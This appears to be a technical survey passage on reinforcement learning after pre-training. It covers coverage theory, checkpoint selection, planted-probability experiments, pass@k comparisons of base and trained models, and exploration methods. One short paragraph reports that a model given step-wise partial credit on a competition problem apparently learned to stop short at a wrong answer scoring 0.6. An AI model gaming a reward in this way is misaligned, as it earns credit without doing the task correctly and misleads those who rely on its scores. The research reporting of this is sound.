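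For the linear autoregressive models with d weights from the earlier sections, the bound on Cov_N depends on length only through logarithms. With a million examples and N = 1,000, increasing the length from 100 to 10,000 tokens roughly doubles this bound, while the lower bound on the divergence grows by a factor of 100.

This bound is informative only if the number of examples is well above d. A second theorem allows any number of weights and replaces d with two other quantities:

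average Cov_N ≤ √(σ²/(n · log N)) + B²/n,

again up to constants. B is the greatest length of a feature vector when the weight vector has length at most 1. The *inherent variance* σ² adds up, over all positions, how much the features of the next token vary given the text so far. Tokens that the earlier text determines contribute nothing, so σ² is roughly a count of the tokens at which the writer had a real choice. If that count grows with length, σ² does too, and Chen and colleagues prove that the number of examples may then have to grow with length as well. The claim that coverage does not depend on length therefore holds for long responses only when most of their tokens are predictable.

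The assumption that the model class contains the true distribution also matters. In one counterexample with two candidate models, the first is close to the truth on every response and the second does very badly on a few prompts. Training selects the second with probability at least 1/4, however many examples it uses.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length by training small transformers (6 layers and 384 dimensions) to find paths through layered graphs. The training set had 512,000 prompts, and the graphs had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path led to the target. In 5%, half the layers had two usable nodes, and the rule for picking the correct one was too complicated to learn from that much data. The remaining 1% had 16 valid paths, and the path in the training data was picked from these at random. Over 16 training runs, the median final KL divergence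 grew in proportion to the number of graph layers, while the coverage profile stayed the same.

The design of the task makes this outcome likely. A model that guesses at every choice in the hard 5% adds 0.14 to the divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24, but those prompts can add at most 5% to Cov_N. The experiment shows that the two measures can separate in a real transformer, but it does not measure how far they separate in a large model trained on ordinary text.

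### Choosing a checkpoint

A second experiment shows that further training can reduce coverage. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on graphs with four valid paths each. In 90% of the graphs the correct path followed one rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt revealed which rule applied, but only through a calculation too hard for the model to learn. Cross-entropy fell throughout the 50,000 training steps, but coverage was best partway through, when the model gave similar weight to both rules. Coverage then worsened as the model came to favour the more common rule.

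An idealised calculation shows why. A model that follows each rule half the time has a divergence of 0.69 and succeeds on 50% of single attempts. One that follows the common rule 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.33 and succeeds on 82%. But with eight attempts per graph, the first model succeeds on 99.6% of graphs and the second on 95.7%.

Developers cannot compute the coverage profile directly because they don't know π_data(y). Chen and colleagues propose choosing among saved checkpoints with a tournament instead:

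1. Take a set of held-out examples and compute the probability that each checkpoint gives to each of them.
2. For each pair of checkpoints, count the examples to which the second gives at least N times the probability that the first does.
3. Score each checkpoint by its worst result against any rival, and keep the one with the lowest score.

For the two models above with N = 16, model A scores 0%, because model B's probability is never more than four times model A's. Model B scores 10%, so the tournament selects model A for its lower score, while cross-entropy cannot distinguish the two. With N = 2, the tournament would select model B, so a developer first has to decide how many draws per prompt the available compute allows.

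The guarantee holds even if no candidate matches the corpus. With N = 10,000, for example, the winner's Cov at one million is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: the best candidate's Cov at 100, an extra 1%, and a term that shrinks as the number of held-out examples grows. A refined tournament removes the extra 1% but requires sampling from the candidates. On the graph task, the tournament picked checkpoints with higher pass@k than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence. The paper reports no experiments on its other interventions, and this experiment measured repeated sampling without running RL from the chosen checkpoints.

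### Changing the updates or the decoding

The main theorem assumes that training finds the best-fitting model, but pre-training takes gradient steps and typically passes over the data about once. For linear autoregressive models, Chen and colleagues prove that plain gradient steps of a fixed size can leave a Cov_N of order H/(T·log N) after T steps, even when almost every token is predictable. On some prompts the gradient grows with the length of the response, so the step size has to be small to keep training stable. With steps that small, prompts with small gradients take on the order of H steps to learn.

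They fix this by averaging the gradient over a batch and dividing it by its own length plus a constant, which keeps any update from becoming too large. This removes the dependence on H, but the guarantee needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε³ to bring Cov_N down to ε, compared with 1/ε² for the best-fitting model. They suggest that Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, may have a similar benefit because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient, but they have not proved it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also show that, in their own model, shrinking the step when the gradient is large removes the factor of H from the test error, up to logarithmic factors, without using batches.

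In *distillation*, where one model learns from another, the learner has access to the teacher's probability for every token. For this case, Chen and colleagues add up the divergence between teacher and learner along each response and ignore the remaining tokens once the total reaches log N. This recovers the rate of the best-fitting model.

The third proposal takes a gradient step after every token instead of after every response during training, and continues to take gradient steps during generation. The model samples a token, takes a gradient step that makes that token more probable, and samples the next one from the updated weights. It restores the original weights after each response. The resulting Cov_N does not depend on H, and its bound is slightly better than the best-fitting model's. But each sampling query takes more compute, because every token requires a gradient step as well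 as a forward pass.

### A limit on pre-training

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu reach a less encouraging conclusion about what pre-training can contribute. For the linear model with margin γ described earlier, they prove that for every small ε there is a distribution of prompts on which pre-training fails if it uses fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples. Any training method that outputs a linear autoregressive model then produces one whose likelihood quantile at ε is at most k^(−H), where k is the vocabulary size, so the model does no better than random text on the hardest fraction ε of prompts.

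The earlier example with γ = 0.1, in which 100 kinds of prompt have mutually perpendicular features, shows how this can happen. Suppose 50 of these kinds are rare and together make up 2% of prompts. After gradient training on 1,000 examples, each rare kind has only a 33% chance of having appeared. The model's weights for the unseen kinds are still zero, so it chooses every token of its responses to them at random. These kinds make up about 1.3% of prompts. After 10,000 examples, which is 1/(γ²ε) for ε = 0.01, the unseen kinds make up only about 0.04%.

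More pre-training examples remove the barrier, but also most of the need for further training. With adaptive steps, gradient training on n examples reaches an error of about 1/(γ²n), up to a squared logarithm. So once n is large enough for the base model to cover all but a fraction ε of prompts, its error is already close to ε. Because the squared logarithm is about 500 in the earlier example, the theorems do not determine how much post-training could achieve when n is between 1/(γ²ε) and 500/(γ²ε).

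As practical evidence, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compare Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. The post-trained model has the higher likelihood quantile for large ε, but below some ε both quantiles are estimated at zero. They drew only 64 answers per problem, and 64 failures are consistent with a success probability of up to 4.6%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the base model had no chance of solving the hardest problems.

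### Whether the two results conflict

The two papers' bounds are compatible, although the papers appear to disagree about whether ordinary pre-training provides good coverage. When each prompt has one correct response, Cov_N is the fraction of prompts on which that response has probability at most 1/N. The likelihood quantile gives the same relation in reverse, from a fraction of prompts to a probability. The second theorem of Chen and colleagues also applies under the margin condition. Making the correct response nearly certain requires weights of about 1/γ times a logarithm, so B² is about 1/γ² times a squared logarithm. Because the correct tokens are then almost certain, σ² is close to zero. The bound on Cov_N becomes 1/(γ²n) up to logarithmic factors, and the lower bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu is of the same size. Both results imply that the uncovered fraction shrinks in proportion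 to 1/n, and that drawing more samples may not help with what the data missed.

How much remains for training on feedback to do depends on whether the pre-training data contains wrong answers. In the theoretical setup of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, every example shows the correct response, so a base model that sometimes answers a prompt correctly has usually learned to do so reliably. Real corpora contain good and bad answers to the same question. If 10% of the answers to a question are correct, a model that imitates the corpus perfectly will be right 10% of the time, however many examples it has seen. But 44 draws from that model will include a correct answer with 99% probability, so training on feedback can find one in few draws and raise its probability to nearly 1. The theorem about pre-training does not apply to this case, which is probably the more common one in practice.

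Under either result, covering rare problems still takes a lot of data. If a kind of problem makes up one in a million examples and shares nothing with the others, a corpus needs several million examples before it is likely to include one. Shared features can reduce that number, as they can for the search itself.

### Estimating the gain before training

A developer with a finished base model can estimate from its samples how much training on feedback could achieve. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for the increase in average reward from the base model to the optimum of the KL-regularised objective:

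gain = β · [KL(π_opt ‖ π_base) + KL(π_base ‖ π_opt)].

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*. The formula follows from writing the reward as β log(π_opt(y)/π_base(y)) + β log Z. When we average this over responses from π_opt and subtract its average over responses from π_base, the constant β log Z cancels, leaving β times the sum of the two divergences. In the one-in-a-million example with β = 0.0724, the divergences are 6.21 and 0.69. Their sum times β is 0.50, which matches the rise in the probability of a correct response from almost zero to one half.

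Earlier work described the gain as growing with the square root of the KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their formula disproves this, but the two nearly agree when the trained model stays close to the base model. Each divergence is then approximately the variance of the reward divided by 2β², so the gain is about √(2 · variance · KL).

The formula contains π_opt, which nobody has before training. But the gain also equals the covariance, under the base model, between the reward r(y) and the weight exp(r(y)/β)/Z. One can therefore estimate it in three steps:

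1. Draw n responses to a prompt from the base model and score them.
2. Average the rewards, once with equal weights and once with weights proportional to exp(r(y)/β).
3. Subtract the first average from the second.

The same scores give an estimate of KL(π_opt ‖ π_base), which is the weighted average reward divided by β, minus log Z. Without any training, repeating the calculation for different values of β gives the highest reward that any policy can reach at each distance from the base model.

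Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on summaries from a 1-billion-parameter model and on the safety of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. The estimates typically settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly for small β. Best-of-N, with N up to 10,000, came close to the estimated limit at every distance. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. The estimate thus describes what an ideal method could gain, and a particular training run may gain much less.

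The estimate also depends on coverage. If 10,000 draws contain no correct response, all the rewards are equal and the estimated gain is zero for every β. In the one-in-a-million example this happens 99% of the time, although the true gain at β = 0.05 is 0.998. The estimated KL divergence also cannot exceed log n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 samples, while the optimum in that example has a divergence of about 13.8. An estimate of zero can therefore mean either that training has nothing to gain on the prompt or that the base model has not yet produced a correct response.

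## Experiments that plant the probability of the right answer

The theorems relate the difficulty of training to the probability p that the base model produces a rewarded response. They are hard to check on an ordinary base model because nobody can estimate a very small p by sampling. Large pre-training corpora are also opaque, as *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* points out, so nobody can tell which training data made p small. Experimenters can avoid both problems by setting p themselves, or by using a model simple enough that they can compute p exactly.

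### One quotation and four models

In one set of experiments, researchers rewarded language models for producing a particular film quotation. They started with four open Qwen models and fine-tuned two copies of each, one to produce the quotation more often and one to produce it less often. They then ran RL with a reward of 1 for the quotation, reduced by up to half for extra words, and 0 for anything else. The figures come from 10,000 samples before training and 10,000 after it.

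| Model | Raised copy, before | Raised copy, after | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.12% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% |

The lowered copies never produced the quotation, before or after training. Qwen3-8B gives the clearest comparison, because the same network with the same reward learned the quotation perfectly or not at all, depending on the earlier fine-tuning. Its lowered copy may still have had up to a 0.03% chance of producing the quotation, since that is consistent with no successes in 10,000 samples.

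The KL penalty in the training objective is unlikely to have kept Qwen3-1.7B's final rate low, provided that all the runs used the same penalty. Training multiplied Qwen2-7B's odds of producing the quotation by about 27,000, so the penalty allowed at least that large an increase. By the formula for the optimal policy, it would allow the same factor for Qwen3-1.7B, which would take that model from 0.48% to above 99%, but it reached only 10%.

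A shortage of successes explains the results better. At the initial probabilities, a run that draws eight responses in each of 100 steps would produce an average of 28 successes with Qwen2-7B, four with Qwen3-1.7B and two or three with Qwen2-1.5B. Even Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps before it improved quickly. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate had already risen twentyfold, so it might have succeeded in a longer run.

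The researchers also tried a graded reward based on *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the quotation. This raised the final rate of Qwen3-1.7B from 10% to 48.8% and that of Qwen2-1.5B from 0.71% to 7.0%, while Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. Under a graded reward, two wrong responses can receive different scores, so training can start without an exact success. But a near copy also receives almost as much reward as the exact quotation, which may be why the raised copy of Qwen3-1.7B did worse with the graded reward than with the exact-match reward.

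A second task used a problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of 128 samples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised this to 10.2%. Another copy was first fine-tuned on a correct derivation, which raised its success rate to 26.6%, and the same reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.9%. When training gave partial credit for five steps of the solution, as judged by a 32-billion-parameter model, the model without fine-tuning reached 92.2%.

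A model that started with a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation learned it almost perfectly, while one that started at 3.9% on the mathematics problem stalled. The 3.9% is an estimate from only 128 samples, so the true probability could be below 2% or above 8%. The tasks also differ in that every success on the quotation reinforces the same few words, whereas correct solutions to the problem can take different routes.

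The partial credit in this experiment was unusually informative, because the researchers wrote the five steps specifically for this problem. Even so, on the copy that fine-tuning had steered away from the solution, the average reward rose to about 0.6 but the model never answered correctly. The scheme gave exactly 0.6 for the answer 118, which comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice, so this copy may have learned to stop one step short.

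### Puzzle games with a known best move

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) controlled p more tightly by writing the whole pre-training corpus. Their models play short text games about leaving a room. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key opens the chest four times in five and the hammer does nothing. In a changed game, the key never works and the hammer does. Every failed attempt gets the reply "nothing", so the player cannot tell bad luck from a changed game. The tests use nine such pairings of an obstacle with its usual tool, and the corpus contains 30 others.

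If 5% of games are changed, Bayes' rule gives the probability of being in one after k failures with the key:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.2^k).

The probability b that the hammer will work is 21% after one failed attempt with the key, 57% after two and 87% after three. A player with one attempt left has a probability b of winning with the hammer and 0.8·(1 − b) with the key, so the hammer is better once b exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. The optimal policy is therefore to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

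The corpus was nine million games by a scripted player that switched with probability b instead of always making the better choice. A network with 10.7 million parameters learned to imitate this player closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. These rates moved to 10% and 77%, both closer to the optimal choice. RL did not make the model favour the key, although the key earned most of the rewards.

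#### Making the switch rare

They made the right move rare by replacing most of the scripted player's games with games by a player that switched only after four failures, too late to win under the time limits used in RL. Corpora with the same random seed contained the same games and differed only in who played them. Any systematic difference after RL therefore came from how often the early switch appeared in the corpus, which ranged from once in 23 to once in 23,000 of the decisions made after two failures.

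They trained ten base models at each of seven levels of rarity and ran GRPO on each with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts. Every run had 200 steps of 512 attempts, or 102,400 attempts. During training, they logged how often the model reached each decision and how often it tried the alternative tool there. They also computed the exact probability of each action before and after training.

A run *took off* if it clearly raised the probability of switching for more than half of the nine pairings. Twenty-one of 30 runs took off at one in 23, 10 of 30 at about one in 116, and none of 90 at one in 232 or rarer. In those 90 runs, training removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the base model had given to the hammer. This resembles the wrong-method example of Barzilai and colleagues, in which the update strengthens whatever currently succeeds most often.

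Of the 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine pairings, 138 for none and only 19 for some. The same base model could succeed with one group size and fail with another.

#### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict take-off from the base model alone. Let q be the probability that one attempt at a changed game switches after two or three failures and wins. For groups of N attempts, with each problem shown r times, the expected number of groups containing at least one such win is

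D = sum over problems of r · [1 − (1 − q)^N].

Fitted to 400 runs, their curve for the probability of take-off can be written as

1 − exp(−(D/45)^1.5).

It gives a 10% chance at D = 10, 50% at about 35 and 90% at about 80. The exponent would be 1 if each successful group had the same independent chance of triggering learning. An exponent of 1.5 suggests that successes build on one another.

The count explains why large groups did worse on the same number of attempts. With groups of 256, a run includes only 400 problems, of which about 20 are changed games where switching can win, so D cannot exceed about 20 however many attempts succeed. One run in ten took off, compared with nine in ten for groups of 4 or 16. When the experimenters showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs took off.

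More training also made the rarer switch, at one in 232, learnable. Based on the count, about half the runs should succeed with four times the original training budget, and most with eight times. The predicted total across 20 runs at these two budgets was 15.1 successes, and 15 runs succeeded.

Repeating problems helped more than predicted. With the number of groups held fixed, about six runs out of ten were predicted to succeed, however often each problem was repeated. Showing each problem 1, 4, 8, 32 or 64 times led to 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10 successes, respectively. Practice had raised q, which after 100 steps was six times its initial value on problems the model had seen eight times and 2.5 times its initial value on separate test problems. In runs without repetition, q on the test problems fell to 0.7 times its initial value.

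Restarting from the base model discarded this progress. When the experimenters used the same total budget for one, two, four or eight separate runs, at least one run took off for 9, 7, 5 and 3 of ten seeds, respectively. An exponent above 1 implies some loss from splitting the budget. If a single long run has a 90% chance of taking off, the fitted curve gives an 80%, 68% and 55% chance that at least one of two, four and eight shorter runs does. The observed loss was larger, but ten seeds are too few to conclude much from the difference.

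They repeated seven of these tests under twelve changes to the training recipe, for a total of 910 runs including those with the original recipe. Counting successful groups always predicted take-off better than counting attempts or distinct problems, but the number of successful groups required varied. Lower learning rates or plain gradient descent raised it by a factor of two to three, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. Changing the model size between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters made no detectable difference. The figure of 35 is therefore specific to these games and the original recipe, and a curve fitted to the other recipes failed to predict the results for lower learning rates or new model sizes.

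### Prompts that start near zero

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu did not choose which prompts would be hard in their synthetic experiment, but their model is linear, so every probability can be computed exactly. On the four hard prompts, out of 32, the probability of the right answer started below 10^-12 and improved only with process rewards. Pre-training used 256,000 labelled examples, or about 8,000 for each prompt, so a lack of data did not make these four hard.

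A model can get most tokens right and still have a probability this small of producing the right answer. If it gets each token right 80% of the time, it writes a whole 128-token response correctly with probability 4 × 10^-13. Most of its responses still begin with correct tokens, which process rewards can reinforce.

Training curves for 16 points show that, with outcome rewards, points whose probability of the right answer started near zero stayed there, while those that started higher improved. If training never solved the four hard points but solved the other 28, the test error would level off at 12.5%.

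Each point gets about 128,000 draws over the run. If a point's success probability stayed at its initial value of 10^-5, those draws would produce about one success on average. At 10^-12, the run would have to be about eight million times longer to produce one.

### How the thresholds compare with 1/p

The theory of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu requires a certain number of successful searches, each of which takes about 1/p draws. The puzzle games fit this form well. As long as successes are rare within a group, D is close to q times the number of attempts at changed games. An even chance of take-off then requires about 35/q such attempts, and halving q doubles that number. The theory doesn't predict the 35, because its margin γ describes a linear model and has no measured equivalent in the transformers that played the games.

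The evidence for 1/p scaling covers only a limited range. The rarest switch tested with extra budget appears once in 232 decisions. For a switch ten times rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculate that half the runs would take off with about 40 times the original budget, but they did not test this. Their calculation uses the base model's q for the entire run. The theoretical algorithm keeps drawing from the base model, whereas GRPO draws from a policy that may become less likely to take the rare action before a success occurs. Rarer switches could therefore need a larger budget than 1/p scaling predicts.

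The other two experiments support the direction of the prediction but don't show the shape of the curve. The quotation task has few starting points, and each comes from a different model or a differently fine-tuned copy. In the linear experiment, the four hard points lie so far below what the run could find that any law in which the required compute is anywhere near 1/p would predict the same flat line.

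### Transfer depends on how the task was built

In one of the puzzle runs, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine pairings during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. How often a run tried the tool at a particular decision poorly predicted whether that decision improved. Successes on other pairings had reinforced a general rule, to try the other tool after the usual one fails. A theory in which the model must search separately on each prompt would have predicted no improvement on this pairing.

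The games make such transfer easy because all 39 pairings follow one pattern, in a language of 108 tokens. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that every success therefore strengthens one shared mechanism. That would also explain why runs learn all nine pairings or none, but the researchers have not looked for the mechanism inside the networks.

The linear experiment was built the other way. Some of its features link each token to the previous one and are the same for all prompts. The features that depend on the prompt are nearly perpendicular between clusters and have several times more influence on which token is correct, so progress on the other points did not visibly help the four hard ones. The quotation task has only one target, so it cannot measure transfer between prompts.

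The experimenters therefore decided in advance how much a success on one prompt could help the model with other prompts. They also set how rare the right answer would be, either directly or through an artificial pre-training task, so the results can't show how many real problems have a p of one in a hundred and how many have a p of one in a billion. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to use their games with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and ordinary pre-training. Its final version won only 60% of the normal games, and nearly all its losses came from replies that were not valid actions. They could not run RL on it or count its successful groups.

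## Measurements on open language models

Researchers cannot set or directly compute the probability that an ordinary language model solves a real problem, so they estimate it by sampling. Their usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. For a problem the model solves with probability p per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is near 0 when p is far below 1/k and near 1 when p is far above it. A benchmark's pass@k is therefore roughly the share of problems on which p exceeds 1/k, and so is an empirical counterpart of the coverage profile.

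Researchers often draw more than k responses to reduce the noise. Tuyls and colleagues, for example, draw n responses to each problem, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n include a correct one. With n = 256 and a single correct response, it is 50% at k = 128 and 100% at k = 256. When k is as large as n, one response can decide whether a problem counts as solved. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one such response moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.

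### Guesses, cut-offs and memorised answers

A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once when k, the number of attempts, is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. On AIME 2024 it produced a valid derivation for five out of six, excluding one ambiguous case. Guesses inflate the score on hard problems, but they did not account for most of it in this small check.

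The sampling settings also affect measured coverage. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a *top-p* cut-off of 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A response that needs any other token can never appear, however large k is. The base model in the theorems has no such cut-off, so these measurements can understate that model's coverage.

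Benchmarks can also be *contaminated*, meaning that their problems and answers appeared in the pre-training data. A base model may then recall an answer it could not work out, and its pass@k overstates how well it would do on new problems. Reading the derivations can't rule this out, because a model can recall a whole solution. Testing on problems written after the model's release avoids contamination.

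### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by RL on verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The other groups had trained these models with GRPO on the training problems from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. The base and trained models received the same prompts, without worked examples.

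The trained models did better at k = 1, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested two trained models known for high AIME scores. These started up to nearly 30% ahead of their base models but still fell behind as k grew. The same pattern appeared in mathematics problems with images and in programming, where test suites make it nearly impossible to pass by guessing.

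An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves every problem 2% of the time. Training raises this to 90% on four-fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The trained model leads at k = 1 (72% against 2%), the two are level at about k = 80, and the base model leads at k = 256 (99% against 80%).

Yue and colleagues found that training increased both the number of Minerva problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved nearly every time and the number that it never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

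The researchers also ran six training algorithms themselves, all on the same 2,000 competition problems. In one run, accuracy on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On held-out problems from the same source, single-attempt accuracy stayed at least 42 points below the base model's pass@256 under all six algorithms.

Part of this gap may arise because these runs drew only eight responses per problem. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has a 72% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, but only a 4% chance in a group of eight. Training therefore seldom rewards success on such problems, even though the evaluation counts them as solvable by the base model, and updates from other problems can make success on them even less likely. With groups of 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large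 k. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 lowered pass@128 considerably and left single-attempt accuracy about the same. In the theory of Bu and colleagues, a penalty preserves rare methods only if its coefficient is large.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL training adds no new reasoning and that the base model bounds what the trained model can do. Part of their evidence is that the base model gives the trained model's responses a high probability per token, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it stayed well above its base model throughout the pass@k curve. A network of that size can therefore represent better solutions than RL found, which points to the search as the cause of the limit.

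### The case for expansion

Tuyls and colleagues describe an experiment with the opposite result, in which Liu and colleagues trained for many more steps than usual and periodically reset the reference policy in the KL penalty. This raised pass@k above the base model's on a variety of reasoning tasks. If each reset makes the current policy the new reference, the formula for the optimal policy may explain why the resets matter. One stage of training can multiply the odds of a good response relative to a bad one by at most exp(R_max/β). If every stage reaches its optimum, m stages can multiply them by up to exp(m·R_max/β), the same as a single stage with a penalty of β/m. A long run with resets therefore lets the policy move further from the base model, and it also draws more samples.

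*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum yields gains beyond the base model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also cite Wen and colleagues (2026), who argue that outcome rewards lead to correct reasoning and genuinely improve on the base model.

If the base model's late successes were mostly guesses, scoring the reasoning as well as the answer would lower its curve at large k more than the trained model's. In the hand check by Yue and colleagues, the trained model had valid derivations for 23 out of 25 rarely solved problems on GSM8K and four out of six on AIME 2024, slightly fewer than the base model in both cases. These samples are too small to rank the models, but the results give no sign that guessing created the base model's lead.

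Karan and Du (2026) addressed the dispute by studying how much a model's output can improve without training. One can sharpen the output during sampling, for example by squaring the probability of every response and rescaling. According to Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, they found that sampling from a sharpened base model can match or outperform RL. This sharpening uses no reward, so where it matches RL, the improvement did not depend on discovering new responses. It works only if correct responses are already among the more probable ones. When one wrong response has nearly all the probability, squaring and rescaling lowers the probability of a correct response from one in a million to about one in a trillion.

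Tuyls and colleagues found direct signs of sharpening in a trained model. They drew one response to each MATH test problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after GRPO, and computed the probability of each response under the original model. The original model tended to assign higher probability to the responses drawn after GRPO than to its own.

The comparison of Qwen3-8B with its base model on MATH-500 is also relevant to the dispute. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile except at small ε, where both estimates were zero. Each model's estimate reaches zero when ε falls to the fraction of problems it never answered correctly in 64 attempts, which is 1 minus pass@64. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu interpret the zeros as evidence that post-training did not extend the range of problems the model can solve. But they drew only 64 answers per problem and used cut-offs that removed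 unlikely tokens, so more samples from the full distribution might reveal a difference between the models. The comparison also reflects all of Qwen3-8B's post-training, which may include more than RL.

### Starting RL during pre-training

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) varied the base model and kept the RL method the same. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematical text, and saved intermediate checkpoints. They then ran GRPO to convergence from each checkpoint.

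RL worked surprisingly early in the model's development. After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, a fifth of what a standard rule for efficient training recommends for this size, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, although the model never trained on a written solution to these problems during RL. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, however, some random seeds failed to improve. The reported accuracies, including the 18%, leave those runs out, so a developer who can do only one run should expect less on average. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw similar variation in their puzzle games, where some runs improved sharply and others with the same setup did not.

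On the harder MATH problems, RL from the checkpoints did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

- A model with 4 billion parameters, pre-trained on the same tokens, started from a higher accuracy but gained no more from RL than the smaller model.
- A 1-billion-parameter model that received another 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning gained substantially more from RL and matched supervised fine-tuning.

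Pre-training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model took about four times as much, while the extra data added only about 20%. The larger model also needs about four times the computation for each token it samples during RL. In this experiment, the extra data helped RL more despite requiring much less computation. The experiment covers only one kind of task, one increase in data and one increase in model size, so it doesn't establish how data and size trade off in general.

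A checkpoint's pass@k before RL generally predicted its pass@k afterwards on both GSM8K and MATH. Drawing more responses per problem did not change the final result. This would make sense if the number of responses mainly affects how soon correct ones appear, since all the runs continued to convergence.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing of what a model can solve to supervised fine-tuning rather than to RL. On GSM8K, RL from a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Their conclusion does not easily explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who also used models trained by RL directly from base models. The choice of k may account for some of the difference. In the earlier example with crossing curves, the trained model leads by 80% to 48% at k = 32 and falls behind only beyond k = 80.

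Written solutions helped most when there were many per problem. Fine-tuning on all of the roughly 23 solutions per problem in the training data gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K than RL did. With only one solution per problem, averaging an RL update and a supervised update at every step gave the best pass@32 but somewhat reduced single-attempt accuracy. Demonstrations can therefore cover solutions that the model's own sampling misses.

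*RL Should Be Used to Adjust Foundation Models, NOT Abused*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that reliable RL requires supervised training first and that RL rarely creates new abilities with a reasonable amount of compute. The GSM8K results show that RL can work without a separate fine-tuning stage, but the failed seeds and the weaker results on MATH are more consistent with the paper's concerns about reliability.

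### Choosing which responses to check

Tuyls and colleagues tested active exploration with a method called *RepExp*, which applies the elliptical norm to a language model's own internal representations. At test time it works as follows:

1. Draw a large pool of responses to a problem, usually 6,400.
2. Represent each response by the average of the model's last-layer activations over all its tokens, compressed to 512 numbers.
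3. Pick one response at random, then repeatedly pick the one whose representation is least familiar given those already picked.
4. Check the responses in that order.

They compared the number of checks needed with checking the same pool in random order:

| Model | Task | Effect of RepExp |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GSM8K, MATH, Python programs (MBPP+), arithmetic puzzles (Game of 24) | over 50% more efficient on each task |
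| Phi-4 | hardest Game of 24 puzzles | 3 times as efficient |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH, with four ways of sampling the pool | 3 to 6 times as efficient |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | mathematics and programming tasks | no gain, or a loss |
| ESM3-open, a protein model | plausible protein sequences | 6.7 checks instead of 240.3 |

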